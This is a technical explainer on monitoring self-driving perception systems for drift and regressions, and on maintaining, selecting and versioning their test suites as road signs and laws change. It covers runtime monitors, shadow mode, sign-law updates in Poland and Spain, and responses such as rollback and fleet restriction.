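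Waiting for three alarms in a row may still leave many false alarms, because neighbouring frames look almost the same. An odd shadow may set off the monitor for three seconds, or 30 frames. If the 360 false alarms an hour come in 12 runs of this length, the three-frame rule still leaves 12 false alarms an hour. If frames were independent, it would leave only one about every 28 hours (36,000 · 0.01³ = 0.036 an hour).

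Published monitors have false-alarm rates far above 1 per cent. To catch 80 per cent of the frames with a missed object, TRIM also had to flag 50 per cent of the frames without one. To catch 95 per cent, it had to flag 76 per cent. At ten frames a second, the 80 per cent setting would produce about 15,000 false alarms an hour. Yatbaz and colleagues therefore recommend using TRIM alongside other evidence, not as an alarm on its own.

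A weak monitor can still save annotators some work. About 15 per cent of TRIM's test frames contained a missed object. If the monitor is set to catch half of these frames, it also flags 24 per cent of the others, so about 27 per cent of the flagged frames contain a miss. An annotator will therefore find errors almost twice as fast by labelling flagged frames as by labelling random ones. The developer can also watch the average alarm rate over thousands of hours. A rise from 1.0 to 1.5 per cent may be informative even though single alarms are not.

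### Repeated passes with random dropout

Dropout switches off a random share of a network's internal signals. Developers normally use it only in training, to stop the network from relying too heavily on any one signal. Vogt and colleagues also use it on the road. They run the same image through a segmentation network several times, with different signals switched off each time, and check whether the answer for each pixel changes. Their uncertainty score for a pixel is

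u = 1 − exp(m/n) / Σ exp(vᵢ/n)

Here n is the number of passes, vᵢ is the number that predicted class i, and m is the largest vᵢ. The sum covers only classes that at least one pass predicted. If all five passes predict "road", u is 0. If four predict "road" and one predicts "pavement", u is 0.35, and a three-to-two split gives 0.45. The frame's score is the average of u over its pixels.

To test the score, Vogt and colleagues trained networks only on daytime or clear-weather images and compared uncertainty with the true error on labelled images from other conditions. The rank correlation was 0.77 at night, 0.71 in rain, 0.68 at dawn and 0.66 in snow. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that sorting the images by uncertainty also sorts them by error, and 0 would mean no relation. In the familiar conditions it was 0.68 and 0.74, so the score worked about equally well in familiar and unfamiliar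 conditions. They warn that the method tends to underestimate the error, but they base this on correlations below 1, which measure how well the score orders the images, not how large the errors are. A developer would have to calibrate the score on labelled images to learn how large an error it implies.

Five passes also take five times the computation of one. A version that needs less computation makes one pass per frame and compares the outputs from the last few frames. With three frames at 30 frames a second, the average uncertainty was 0.033, compared with 0.022 for three passes on the same frame. At lower frame rates it rose to 0.058, because more of the scene changed between frames. This version can therefore register fast movement as uncertainty.

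Averaging over the frame makes the method unsuitable for small signs. A sign 40 pixels square covers less than 0.1 per cent of a 1,920 by 1,080 frame, so even complete disagreement between passes about the sign barely changes the frame's score. A developer could average over each detected box instead, but a sign that no pass detects has no box. If the network makes the same mistake in every pass, the measured uncertainty is zero.

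### Distance from the training data

A developer can also measure how much current images differ from training images without running the detector. Suppose 20 per cent of the sign pictures in the training set have an average brightness below 50 on a scale from 0 to 255, compared with 65 per cent of this week's. The cumulative curves of the two sets are then 45 percentage points apart at a brightness of 50. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is the largest gap between the curves, so it is at least 0.45 here. The Wasserstein distance is the area between them, so it also reflects many small shifts.

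In *Case study on the use of the SafeML approach*, Bergler, Tavakoli Kolagari and Lundqvist tested five such distances on 23 classes of object cut from street pictures. For each class, they compared the distance between the training and test pictures with the classifier's accuracy. Average accuracy was 91 per cent, but movable barriers scored only 76 per cent and had unusually large distances, which they attribute to the variety of barriers. They report that distance and accuracy are correlated but give no coefficient. Both sets of pictures came from the same dataset, so the experiment compared easy and hard classes rather than the same road before and after a change. The calculation was too slow for real-time use, and they did not settle how large a distance should trigger an alarm.

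A significance test cannot set that threshold for a fleet. For two samples of n independent pictures, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is significant at the 5 per cent level if it exceeds about 1.36 · √(2/n), which is 0.14 for 200 pictures but only 0.002 for a million. With fleet data, almost every week would differ significantly from the training set, usually for harmless reasons such as a change in the time of day when the cars are busiest. Yet a dangerous new sign that appears in one frame in 100,000 would hardly change the distance. Comparing each class separately helps, but live pictures have no labels, so the software has to sort them by the detector's own output, which leaves out any signs the detector misses.

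Some methods go further and estimate the detector's accuracy. The method in *Automated Model Evaluation for Object Detection via Prediction Consistency and Reliability* (2025) runs the detector on labelled images that have been artificially corrupted to varying degrees. It measures how the consistency and confidence of the detector's outputs relate to its accuracy on these images, then uses that relation to estimate accuracy on unlabelled ones. The estimate is likely to be less reliable when real changes, such as a new sign design, do not resemble the artificial corruption.

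*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) finds that one family of estimates based on a detector's outputs tends to overstate performance when conditions change. The size of the overstatement is closely related to how far the mix of predicted classes differs from the true mix. To correct this, the paper uses optimal transport to compare the outputs with a reference that does not depend on the detector's answers. Optimal transport measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another.

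### Disagreement between sensors

Cameras, lidar and radar fail in different ways, so a difference between their outputs can reveal an error. Suppose a camera detector misses 2 per cent of pedestrians and a lidar detector misses 1 per cent. If their errors are independent, both miss the same pedestrian 0.02 per cent of the time, and comparing their outputs reveals 99 per cent of the camera's misses. But if 1 per cent of the encounters happen in dense fog, where each detector misses half the pedestrians, both miss the same pedestrian about 0.27 per cent of the time. A few conditions that impair both sensors can account for most of the errors that the comparison fails to reveal.

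A disagreement between sensors does not show which one is wrong. If the camera reports a pedestrian where the lidar detects nothing, the cause may be a picture on the side of a bus or a real person in dark, wet clothing. A third sensor can help, though not for every task, because only the camera can read a printed speed limit. If a system merges sensor data early, as Waymo's does, the developer needs a separate detector for each sensor to compare them. Yatbaz and colleagues note that adding sensors purely for monitoring is not always worth the cost.

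### Hindsight and two designs that use it

A car usually gets a better view of a sign as it approaches, so the detector's later output can be used to correct its earlier output. Suppose the detector first recognises a stop sign at 20 metres, although the sign was in clear view from 60 metres. At 50 km/h, the car covers those 40 metres in 2.9 seconds, or about 29 frames at 10 frames per second. Software can trace the sign's position back through the recording and mark it as missed in those frames, without an annotator.

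A European patent application, *Performance Monitoring and Evaluation of a Vehicle ADAS or Autonomous Driving Feature* (2021), describes a monitor in the car that finds perception errors without labels. It stores the perception system's outputs for a period, then works backwards from the end to reconstruct the surroundings at an earlier moment. If the reconstruction differs from the original output by more than a set threshold, the monitor sends a report.

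The second design also updates a model in the car. Gyllenhammar, Zandén and Khorsand Vakilzadeh (2023), in *Platform for Perception System Development for Automated Driving Systems*, are the inventors on a European patent granted to Zenseact, a Swedish developer of driving software. The design works in five steps:

1. The car stores the outputs of its approved perception module, preferably for between a few seconds and just under a minute.
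2. Software processes these outputs backwards in time to build a more accurate record of objects, positions and movements, called the baseline.
3. A new module, still under development, processes sensor data from the same period.
4. The software matches the new module's objects with those in the baseline and turns the differences, such as the offset between two boxes, into an error score.
5. An optimisation program adjusts the new module's weights to reduce that score.

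The car can then send its changed weights to a central server, for instance after a set number of updates. The server combines weights from many cars and returns a common version, a method known as federated learning. Sending weights takes far less bandwidth than sending video and reveals less about the places where people drive. The car continues to drive using the approved module, which these updates do not change.

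Neither the application nor the patent is evidence that any car uses the design, and a design can be patented without a road trial.

Hindsight fails if the detector never recognises the sign, even from five metres, because the recording then contains no later detection to compare with the earlier frames. If a lorry hides a sign until the last moment, the software can make the opposite mistake and record a miss when no camera could have seen the sign. *Perception Performance Evaluation of a Vehicle ADAS or ADS* (2021), a related application, adds an outside source by having the car communicate with a second vehicle within its sensors' range. This can help to check how well the car detects vehicles, but not necessarily how well it reads signs.

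The Zenseact design has a further weakness, because Gyllenhammar and colleagues assume that the approved system has proved sufficiently safe and use its processed output as the truth. If that system labelled hand-held stop paddles as speed-limit signs, even at close range, a new module that recognised the paddles correctly would get a worse score, and the update would push it towards the old mistake.

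### Shadow mode

Shadow mode compares a candidate version with the approved one on the same live frames, rather than comparing a system with its own later view, as hindsight does. Software records where the two versions' object lists differ, and annotators need to label only those differences. *Deep Learning Approaches for 3D Medical Scene Completion* (2026) suggests using disagreements in the same way to find performance regressions in models that fill in partial 3D scans.

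In the earlier example of 10,000 signs, the two versions gave 150 negative and 250 positive flips. Annotators would have found them all by labelling those 400 signs, plus any on which the versions gave different wrong answers, instead of all 10,000. They could also have worked out that accuracy had risen by one percentage point, but not that it had risen from 95 to 96 per cent.

A fleet that passes 200,000 stop signs a day would produce 8,000 such disagreements daily at the same rate, still too many to label. A random sample of 400 is enough to estimate how many are negative flips. If 150 of the 400 are, then negative flips make up an estimated 37.5 per cent of all disagreements, give or take about 5 points. Since 4 per cent of signs cause a disagreement, the negative flip rate across all signs is about 1.5 per cent, give or take 0.2 points.

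Manoharan, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Cumulative Consensus Score*, tried to determine which of two detectors is better on an image without using labels. They made nine copies of the image with small changes in brightness, contrast, blur or colour, ran each detector on every copy, and chose the detector whose boxes overlapped more from copy to copy. On 1,000 KITTI images, they compared this choice with the one they would have made using labels. For their main pair of detectors, both methods showed a clear preference on only 130 of the images, and agreed on 95 per cent of those. For an older and a newer version of one design, the newer one trained on more data, agreement was 89 per cent. It fell to 73 per cent when the older detector had trained only briefly.

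On the road, a developer could not select those 130 images without labels. The published shares imply that the score also indicated a winner on roughly 160 images where the labels showed no clear difference. Simpler signals did much worse than the score. Average confidence agreed with the labels on only 55 per cent of the images where both indicated a winner, little better than chance.

Steady boxes can also be wrong. Manoharan and colleagues analyse a simplified case in which a detector finds a single object correctly with probability p in each copy. Two copies then give the same result with probability

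p² + (1 − p)²

This is 0.82 for both p = 0.9 and p = 0.1, so a very good detector and a very bad one would look equally steady. The actual score avoids this problem for missed objects because it is zero when no boxes match, but it is also zero when a detector correctly finds nothing on an empty road. The score compares only the boxes' positions, so a detector that labels a stop sign "no entry" in every copy can still get a perfect score. This gap is serious because the experiments on forgetting suggest that updated detectors often still draw the box but get the label wrong.

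Shadow mode, like a replay of stored frames, doesn't show what would happen if the car acted on the candidate's answers. If the candidate recognises a road sign two seconds late, the delay may appear in the log as a brief disagreement, even if it would have led to hard braking. The car also needs enough spare computing power to run both versions without dropping frames.

### Telling drift from a performance regression

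Suppose a hindsight monitor counts 10 late-recognised signs per 1,000 in September and 21 in December, and the fleet received an update in November. As with a single missed sign, the developer can separate drift from a performance regression by running both versions on recordings from both months:

| Late-recognised signs per 1,000 | September recordings | December recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 10 | 16 |
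| New version | 9 | 21 |

The old version's rise from 10 to 16 is drift. On the December recordings, the new version is late to recognise 5 more signs per 1,000 than the old one, which is a performance regression. The new version was slightly better on the September recordings, so a comparison on those alone would have missed the regression. To get the December figures, the developer can keep the old version running in shadow mode in some cars after the update, or save the raw sensor data and replay it on servers.

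An update also changes the detector's internal signals, so a monitor that uses them may raise more alarms even if the detector is just as accurate as before. Rahman and colleagues assume that the detector's weights stay fixed, so the developer has to train and calibrate their second network again for every version. The old and new alarm rates are then not directly comparable. Dropout has a similar problem, because an update can make a network's answers steadier without making them more accurate.

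Statistical distance computed from the raw images changes with the weather, the roads and the cameras, but not when only the weights change. If late recognitions rise sharply after an update while the distance from last month's images stays small, the update is the more likely cause. A rare new sign can still cause drift without noticeably changing the distance.

### Errors that both versions share

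In the example of 10,000 signs, both versions were wrong on 250. Wherever they gave the same wrong answer, shadow mode would have recorded an agreement. These errors are often weaknesses the old version already had, such as failing to recognise snow-covered signs. Versions that share training data tend to make the same mistakes, and using distillation or pseudo-labels from the old model to train the new one increases the overlap.

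Annotators can find errors that both versions make by also labelling a random sample of the frames on which they agree. If both versions misread 2.5 per cent of signs, a random sample of 1,000 signs will contain about 25 of these errors. If an error affects only one sign in 10,000, annotators would have to check about 30,000 signs to have a 95 per cent chance of finding an example, by the rule of three.

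A stored map can help select recordings to check for errors. If it shows a stop sign at a junction and neither version reports one, the software can save the recording for an annotator, who may find a snow-covered sign, a parked lorry in the way, or an empty pole where the city has removed the sign. Once labelled, the snow-covered sign can become a new test case. This check cannot detect a missed temporary stop sign, because the map does not show it.

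## Keeping the test suite current as roads, signs and standards change

Annotators can turn each confirmed error from the road into a new test case, but some changes a suite needs will never show up as errors. If a government gives an existing sign a new meaning, the detector's answer may match the stored label even though both are now wrong. Someone therefore has to compare the suite regularly with current roads, vehicles and laws.

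### How stored cases go out of date

When a fleet moves to a new city, the old cases remain correct, but the suite contains none of the local signs. If the fleet adds a new type of vehicle, such as a van whose camera sits a metre higher than a saloon car's, the suite has no pictures of signs from the new angle. When the developer replaces a camera, software can convert old frames to the new camera's resolution and colours, but the frames keep the blur and noise of the old lens. The developer therefore has to record some cases again, preferably at the same signs, so that testers can compare the two cameras on the same objects.

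Governments also change the signs themselves. A Spanish decree consolidates the country's catalogue of signs and road markings (BOE, 2025). The reform added some signs, removed others, and changed the design or code of several more (Ministerio del Interior, 2025). It took effect on 1 July 2025, but road authorities are replacing the physical signs gradually. The test suite therefore needs pictures of both the old and new designs. If only a sign's code changed, updating the existing labels is enough. Test cases with an abolished sign have to stay until authorities have removed the last such sign from the roads.

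A new traffic rule can make a test less relevant without making any label wrong. RACVN's *España redefine la movilidad con el nuevo Reglamento de Circulación 2026* (2026), from a Spanish motoring club, explains that flashing amber for vehicles is generally no longer allowed at the same time as green for pedestrians. The change is part of the reform in BOE's *Real Decreto 518/2026* (2026). A stored picture that shows both lights is still labelled correctly, but a simulated test in which the car turns during flashing amber, across a crossing where pedestrians have a green light, now covers a situation that should become rare. The developer also has to relabel old cases whenever it changes its own labelling rules, as in the earlier example of boxes that leave out the pole.

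### Adding one new sign

Poland introduced several new road signs in February 2026. The regulation, Dziennik Ustaw's *Rozporządzenie zmieniające rozporządzenie w sprawie znaków i sygnałów drogowych* (2026), is dated 14 January and was published on 4 February. It took effect on 19 February, according to Gazeta Prawna's *Nowe znaki drogowe już obowiązują* (2026). One of the signs, F-24 ("wrong way"), shows a hand with a no-entry symbol and warns drivers who are about to enter a motorway or expressway against the traffic. A developer running robotaxis in Poland might want to add this sign to its test suite.

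The developer first needs pictures of F-24. Ciepielewski (2026) reports in *Nowe znaki na polskich drogach. Zmiany weszły w życie* that the national road authority was already using the sign before it had a legal basis, so the fleet's old recordings may contain some. But the sign faces drivers going the wrong way, so a car driving correctly mostly passes behind it or records its front at an angle from the junction. For frontal views, the developer has to send a test car to a closed slip road or make artificial pictures. By the rule of three, the developer would need about 300 different signs, all recognised, to show that the miss rate is below 1 per cent.

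Annotators then need a written rule, such as to draw one box around the whole board, label it F-24, and not label the no-entry symbol inside it as a second sign. Two people can label each picture independently, and a third can settle disagreements.

The developer should set the pass criterion before running any model. A car entering a slip road at 40 km/h travels 5.6 metres in the half-second that the software might need to react, and about 21 metres while braking to a stop at 3 metres per second squared. It must therefore recognise the sign at least 26 metres away. A sensible criterion might require F-24 to enter the object list by the time the car is 35 metres from the sign, and to stay there. The criterion also needs a strict limit on false detections of F-24 on motorways, where traffic is fast.

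Next the developer looks for old cases whose expected answer has changed. Some stored pictures may already contain F-24 boards that annotators left unlabelled or marked as "no entry". Unless someone corrects these labels, a model that recognises the boards will fail the test. The same regulation also gives an old code, E-20a, a new meaning. Until February, it meant a green exit board without a junction number, on roads other than motorways and expressways. That board is now a form of E-20, and E-20a means the junction number on a motorway or expressway. A search for new codes would miss this change, because E-20a appears in both the old and new lists.

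Old sign designs stay valid for up to ten years, until road authorities replace them, so the developer has to keep pictures of them in the test suite. It helps to label what a picture shows, such as "green exit board without number", and to store the sign's legal meaning in a separate table with a country and a start date. When the law changes, the developer can then edit one line of the table instead of thousands of labels.

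Suppose version 41 of the suite has 10,000 cases. Version 42 changes the expected answer in 60 of them and adds 300 pictures of F-24. The developer runs the old and new models on version 42:

| Cases in version 42 | Number | Old model right | New model right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 9,940 | 9,550 | 9,560 |
| New expected answer | 60 | 5 | 54 |
| F-24 | 300 | 0 | 282 |
| Total | 10,300 | 9,555 | 9,896 |

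The new model's overall accuracy is 3.3 percentage points higher, but nearly all of this gain comes from the new sign and the corrected labels. The unchanged cases are the place to look for a performance regression. Their net gain is only 10 cases, which could consist of 100 positive and 90 negative flips. The old model gets every F-24 case wrong because it has no F-24 class. This is an original weakness rather than a loss, since the boards were on the roads before the law changed.

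If the old model had passed 9,600 cases in version 41, its score would fall from 96.0 to 92.8 per cent even though its weights had not changed. Every result therefore needs the suite's version number as well as the model's. The record for version 42 should list each case the developer added, changed or removed, with the reason and the person who approved it. The developer also has to keep version 41, or nobody can repeat the earlier tests.

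### Artificial pictures and their expected answers

Software can alter existing photographs to produce views that cars rarely record. *TigAug* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this with traffic lights. The program adds effects such as rain, fog, overexposure and motion blur to labelled photographs. It can also recolour, move, copy, rotate or shrink the lights.

Testers don't have to label the altered pictures, because the alteration determines the expected answer. Adding fog should not change the answer, while turning a red light green should change it from red to green. Testers call such a rule a metamorphic relation. When the program recolours a light, it also turns it upside down so that the lit bulb is in the right place for its new colour. The original pictures still need labels, because a detector that misses the light both with and without fog would give matching answers and pass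 the fog test.

Lu and colleagues tested four detectors on altered versions of two public datasets. Mean average precision fell by an average of 39.8 per cent, with the smallest drop for shrunken lights (17.1 per cent) and the largest for rotated ones (63.9 per cent). Part of this drop probably comes from unrealistic pictures, because scores dropped less when the team removed pictures that graduate students had judged unnatural. The students judged an average of 27.9 per cent of the altered pictures from one dataset unnatural. The share was below 10 per cent for rain, exposure, blur and shrinking, but ranged from 32 to 56 per cent for the other alterations. The program that altered the pictures took an average of 0.88 seconds per picture, whereas the inspection took two person-months.

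Retraining with some of the altered pictures raised average precision on altered test pictures by 67.5 per cent, but hardly changed it on the original photographs. The same program made the altered pictures for both training and testing, so the detectors may partly have learned to cope with its artefacts. For F-24, the developer should make the altered test pictures with different software from the training ones and report the results on them as a separate slice. Real photographs can replace the altered test pictures as test cars collect more.

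### What testers at Zenseact had to change

In *Test Maintenance for Machine Learning Systems*, Berglund, Grube and colleagues (2023) studied how Zenseact, a driving software company, keeps its tests up to date. They interviewed nine employees from five teams for about an hour each, and examined eight test cases and six internal discussions. They focused on teams that build functions, such as emergency braking, that use the perception models' output. When another team retrained a model, these teams' tests often failed, and someone had to find out whether the car had got worse or the test was too strict.

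The table covers six of the eight tests. An intervention is an action such as emergency braking, and the tolerance is how far the result may differ from the expected value:

| Test | What it checked | Age in months | Updates | Updates that changed the tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Number of interventions | 9 | 14 | 13 |
| T2 | Number of interventions | 9 | 6 | 5 |
| T3 | Time of first intervention | 6 | 10 | 7 |
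| T4 | Braking distance | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| T5 | Number of interventions | 15 | 4 | 3 |
| T6 | Whether any intervention occurred | 11 | 10 | no tolerance |

The other two were older tests that Zenseact had merged to form T3. Seven tests had a tolerance, and 41 of the 56 updates to those tests changed the tolerance.

Tests need some tolerance, because one that expects braking at exactly 20 seconds will fail after almost any retraining. Berglund and colleagues suggest allowing 200 milliseconds either way. But a tester who widens the limit after every failure can hide a growing decline in performance. If five updates each delay braking by 100 milliseconds and the tester raises the limit each time, every release will pass its test even though the car ends up braking half a second later, which is about seven metres at 50 km/h.

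It is safer to derive the limit from the distance in which the car has to stop. T4 came closest to this, because its limits came from a car with high-precision GPS. Its tolerance never needed changing, but the test was only five months old. Yes-or-no tests also need maintenance. The study describes T6 as rarely updated, yet lists ten updates by eight people in 11 months.

The study identified 14 factors that affect maintenance. Nine apply to all software, such as communication between teams and the precision of the expected result. The five specific to machine learning are training data, results that vary between runs, models that are hard to explain, the huge range of possible inputs, and the difficulty of testing small parts separately. In one discussion, a test still failed for some employees after a colleague widened its tolerance, because they ran it on different hardware. A contributor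 to another discussion warned that "even if the network statistically improves, it can degrade in one particular sequence".

Of the ten recommendations, four concern machine learning:

- Allow a justified tolerance.
- Use the same hardware for every run.
- Generate many random inputs and check a general property of the output.
- Test a driving function on fixed or recorded model output, so that retraining cannot change the result.

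The last recommendation needs care, because a braking test that uses last year's recorded object lists cannot reveal a fault in this year's detector. The other six apply to any software, and several help people find out why a failure happened and who should deal with it. For example, each test should list the person or team responsible for it.

The study covers one company and a small, hand-picked set of tests, so the proportions may differ elsewhere. Tests of labelled road signs probably need fewer tolerance changes than tests of braking times, but retraining also shifts where detectors place their boxes and how far away they recognise signs.

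### Replays that no longer serve their purpose

A simulated test can keep passing after it stops testing what it was designed to test. Foretellix's *How AI helps Keeping Scenario Tests Aligned With Their True Purpose*, from a company that sells testing software, describes a recording in which a car is travelling at 60 km/h when another car cuts in about 10 metres ahead. Engineers turn the recording into a simulated test in which the other car follows its recorded path. A later version of the software drives the same stretch at 80 km/h. If the other car changes lanes five seconds into the test, the faster car is 28 metres further along than in the recording, so the lane change happens about 18 metres behind it. The software passes the test because the car drives on safely, but it never had to respond to a cut-in.

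Engineers can watch every run to check for this, but that takes too long for a large suite. They can also write a rule for each test, such as a maximum distance at which the other car must cut in. This works well for simple situations, but complicated ones need many rules. Another option is to make the other car react to the test car's position, but this is difficult with recorded traffic because its paths are fixed. Foretellix is developing a method in which an engineer describes the purpose of the test in plain English and an AI model judges whether the run achieved it. The company reports no error rate for this method, so a written rule is the safer choice for the most important tests. If a run breaks the rule, the tester should record it as neither a pass nor a failure and repair the scenario.

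Stored camera frames avoid this problem because they play back the same way whatever the detector outputs. But if a test runs the whole driving software and someone has added the test's temporary stop sign to the stored map, the car will stop even when the detector misses the sign.

A stored test result may also apply only to the software that produced it. Ali examined this in *Testing Deep Learning Systems*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Milano-Bicocca, using SensoDat, a public collection of 32,580 simulated roads. Each road has a pass or fail label from a simulated driver that knew the road's exact course. Ali converted the roads for another simulator without changing their shape and ran other driving models on them. The proportions of passes and failures differed from the original results by 25 to 50 per cent. A judgement that a road is easy therefore has to be tested again for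 each new model, whereas a label such as "stop sign" remains valid because it describes the picture.

### A frozen core, a growing part and rules for retirement

If the suite changes every month, a developer can't tell whether this year's detector is better than one from three years ago. One solution is to freeze a core of, say, 2,000 cases and let the rest of the suite grow. The developer tests each new version on both parts and scores them separately. The core allows comparisons over many years, and the growing part shows how well the detector handles current roads.

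The core should contain cases whose correct answers are unlikely to change, such as pedestrians, lorries and stop signs. If a new law changes an answer, the tester leaves the stored case unaltered but excludes it from the scores of every version being compared. If 20 cases a year were excluded, 1,900 of the 2,000 would still count towards the scores after five years. The core nevertheless becomes less representative of current driving, because its pictures show older cars and come from older cameras.

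The developer also needs rules for removing cases outside the core. Good reasons to remove a case are that the situation can no longer occur in the operational design domain, or that another case is almost identical. In Poland, the first reason may not apply to the old sign designs until 2036. Removing the cases that every version has passed would delete many of the clear, common signs, which are the most serious ones to lose.

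Testers sometimes disable a failing test while they wait for a repair. Berglund and colleagues accept this early in a project, but warn that someone eventually has to repair or remove the test. Giving every disabled test an expiry date would enforce this. When testers merge two tests, as Zenseact did, the record should link the new test to both old ones, or earlier results will be hard to interpret.

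### Choosing which tests to run

Even with retirement rules, suites tend to grow. Ali examined 300 popular open-source deep-learning projects and found that 232 had tests, 128 had tests aimed at the model itself, and 54 ran tests automatically in their GitHub workflows. In 15 projects that Ali followed over ten releases, the number of test files grew between twofold and tenfold, with a median of about 4.5. These were Python projects in many fields, and the number of files is a poor measure of test quality, so the figures are only a rough guide to what a car developer should expect.

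Growth of this size is manageable for stored frames. If the suite of 10,000 clips described earlier grew to 4.5 times its size, a full replay on 100 machines would take about an hour and a quarter instead of 17 minutes. Simulated driving is slower. Bombarda and colleagues needed 59 hours for 224 tests, so a suite 4.5 times as large would take about 266 hours, or 11 days, on one machine.

Ali therefore developed a way to select driving tests. The software divides each simulated road into sections and groups those that have a similar shape and that the car drove in a similar way, judging by its steering, its turning and its distance from the lane centre. It then chooses roads that together represent the groups, and ranks them so that the likeliest failures come first. Ali tested the method on two steering networks, DAVE-2 and Chauffeur, using roads from three generators:

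| Road generator | Tests removed | DAVE-2 failures still found | Chauffeur failures still found |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbieGen | 81% | 79% | 77% |
| Frenetic | 96% | 64% | 64% |
| Frenetic_v | 96% | 85% | 88% |

The method removed 88 to 89 per cent of the tests and still found 73 to 75 per cent of the failures. A random selection of the same size should find 11 or 12 per cent on average, although the thesis gives far lower figures for random selection. Selecting tests by road shape alone worked poorly, and the results were much better when the software also used data on how the car had driven. On average, the first ten tests in the ranking revealed between 62 and 89 per cent of the failures in a set of up to about 970 roads, whereas ten random tests would reveal about 1 per cent.

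The selected tests still missed about a quarter of the failures, which is too many for a release decision. The ranking also uses past failures, so it favours roads already known to be difficult. A case that the old version passed may therefore rank low or be left out, and the tester could miss a regression on it.

A selection made for one model also works less well for another. DAVE-2's own selection found 78.2 per cent of its failures, while the one made for Chauffeur found 70.3 per cent. About 40 per cent of the failures that either selection revealed were common to both networks. Two versions of one detector usually have more in common than these networks, which process images differently, but the developer should still renew the selection after a major update. Like Bombarda and colleagues' ranking, the selection is safest when used only to order the tests.

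### Covering the operational design domain

A large test suite can still leave out whole conditions, such as snow at night. Testers of ordinary software measure coverage as the share of program lines that the tests execute, but this is a poor measure of how thoroughly a neural network has been tested. Ali points out that a project could reach 90 per cent coverage by loading data and running the training program, without checking any predictions.

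A useful measure of a perception system's test suite is how many conditions in the operational design domain have enough test cases. Suppose the domain includes 40 kinds of sign, four light conditions, five kinds of weather and three distances, and each sign can be either clear or partly covered. That gives 4,800 combinations. With 300 pictures of each, the suite would need 1.44 million pictures, many of them showing rare situations.

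Covering every pair of values takes far fewer pictures than covering every combination. The suite would need at least 200, since each of the 40 signs has to appear in all five kinds of weather, and the same pictures can cover most other pairs. But such a suite could contain stop signs in snow, stop signs at night and snow at night without a single stop sign in snow at night. Testers have to add the most dangerous combinations of three or more conditions themselves, choosing them by how severe the harm could be and how often vehicles encounter them. One picture is enough to cover a pair, but reliably estimating how often the system fails on that pair takes hundreds.

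A list of the combinations of signs and weather missing from the test suite is more useful than a coverage percentage. Before a fleet from Phoenix starts work in Denver, the list would show which signs the suite contains only in dry weather. The developer can then collect pictures of those signs in snow before asking for approval to drive in those conditions.

### Tuning to the suite

The sealed suite also needs pictures of new signs, so the developer should divide the junctions among training, the open suite and the sealed suite before annotators label any pictures.

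To check whether engineers have already tuned the model to the open suite, a tester can collect fresh cases of the same kinds. Suppose the current model gets 97 per cent of 10,000 open cases right, but only 94 per cent of 1,000 fresh ones. Chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 1.5 points between samples of this size. But the fresh cases might be harder, perhaps because they were collected in a rainy month. To find out, the tester can run both sets through an old version of the model from before the engineers started using the open suite. If the old version shows the same gap, the fresh cases are harder. If it scores about the same on both sets, tuning is the more likely explanation.

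### Rare events that no suite contains

No test suite will cover every situation that traffic produces. How much this matters depends on how many kinds of rare event there are. Suppose a car meets a rare event once every 10,000 miles on average, so that a fleet driving 200 million miles meets about 20,000 of them. If there are 1,000 equally likely kinds, the fleet will meet each kind about 20 times, and a developer who adds a test case for each kind it meets will cover almost all of them. If there are 100,000 equally likely kinds, the fleet will meet only about 18 per cent of them, and more than four in five later rare events will be of a kind that the suite lacks. Nobody knows which number is closer to the truth, and in real traffic some kinds of rare event are far more common than others.

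A pass therefore cannot prove that a car will handle everything it meets. This limitation matters less when the suite is used to find regressions, because it then only has to cover abilities the developer has already confirmed. If the old version recognised the folding stop sign on a school bus and the new one does not, a single stored case can reveal the loss, even if many other rare events remain unknown.

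Developers can use the random inputs that Berglund and colleagues recommend to create many tests from each stored event. For example, software could place the school bus's sign at 500 different positions and brightness levels and check that the detector finds it every time. These tests only vary events the developer already knows about, so the suite still depends on the fleet for new kinds of events.

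## What follows a failed test, and what recalls show

The mildest response to a failed test is to hold back an update that no car has received yet. More severe responses, in increasing order, are to release the update to only a few cars, return the fleet to the previous version, restrict where and when the cars drive, and take them off the road. Most of these work only if engineers have prepared for them before the failure.

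### Holding back an update

Blocking a release causes little disruption because the cars keep running software that has already passed its tests. The developer needs pass marks set in advance, and someone who can refuse the release and who isn't responsible for meeting its date. Being able to ship parts of an update separately also helps, because otherwise a failure on night-time stop signs will delay an urgent security fix in the same package.

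Delaying an update can also affect safety. In the earlier example of 10,000 signs, blocking the update avoids 150 new errors but leaves 250 old ones uncorrected. But the developer already knows about the old errors and may have worked around some of them, for instance by adding a sign to the map.

An update that passes every stored test can still fail on the road, so Tesla and Waymo have released software in stages. The developer must be able to choose which cars receive the update, record which version each car runs, and halt the rollout remotely. The first cars to receive it should cover every city and time of day. Comparing them with the rest of the fleet then helps separate the effects of the update from those of conditions that affect all the cars, such as a change in the weather.

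A small first group of cars reveals only common faults. Waymo's fleet of about 3,000 cars drove some 2 million miles a week in late 2025, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). One per cent of that fleet would drive 20,000 miles a week. By the rule of three, a week without an incident would show only, with 95 per cent confidence, that incidents happen less than once every 6,700 miles or so. Showing that they happen less than once in a million miles would take 150 weeks without an incident, or 15 weeks with ten per cent of the fleet.

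Staging also delays repairs. If the update fixes a dangerous fault, every car waiting for it still has the fault, so the developer may have to accept a shorter trial than usual.

### Returning to the previous version

A rollback needs the earlier build, including its weights, settings and supporting code, and maps and data that it can still read. If version 12 introduced a new map format and the cars deleted their old maps, version 11 would start without a map. Engineers should rehearse the rollback on parked cars before they release the update. They should also run the current test suite on the old version, because it may not recognise signs introduced since its release.

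Rolling back also restores the faults that the update fixed. In the example, the fleet would regain 150 signs but lose 250, one of which may have been the reason for the update. A rollback helps only with a performance regression, since drift and original weaknesses affect the previous version too.

### Restricting or stopping the fleet

Narrowing the operational design domain can avoid an update's losses while keeping most of its gains. The update in the example had a net loss of 10 cases among night-time stop signs and a net gain of 110 elsewhere, so the developer could bar the cars from driving at night. A restriction can also protect passengers from drift and from weaknesses the model had from the start while engineers work on a repair.

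The operator needs controls that quickly restrict driving by road, hour and weather, and a safe way to get cars out of the excluded area. The operator must also be able to identify the excluded condition without relying on the faulty perception. A ban on driving after sunset is easy to enforce, for example, but a ban on passing half-covered stop signs is not, because the car would have to detect the sign to avoid it. The main drawback is lost service, which can be substantial if the restriction covers the busiest hours.

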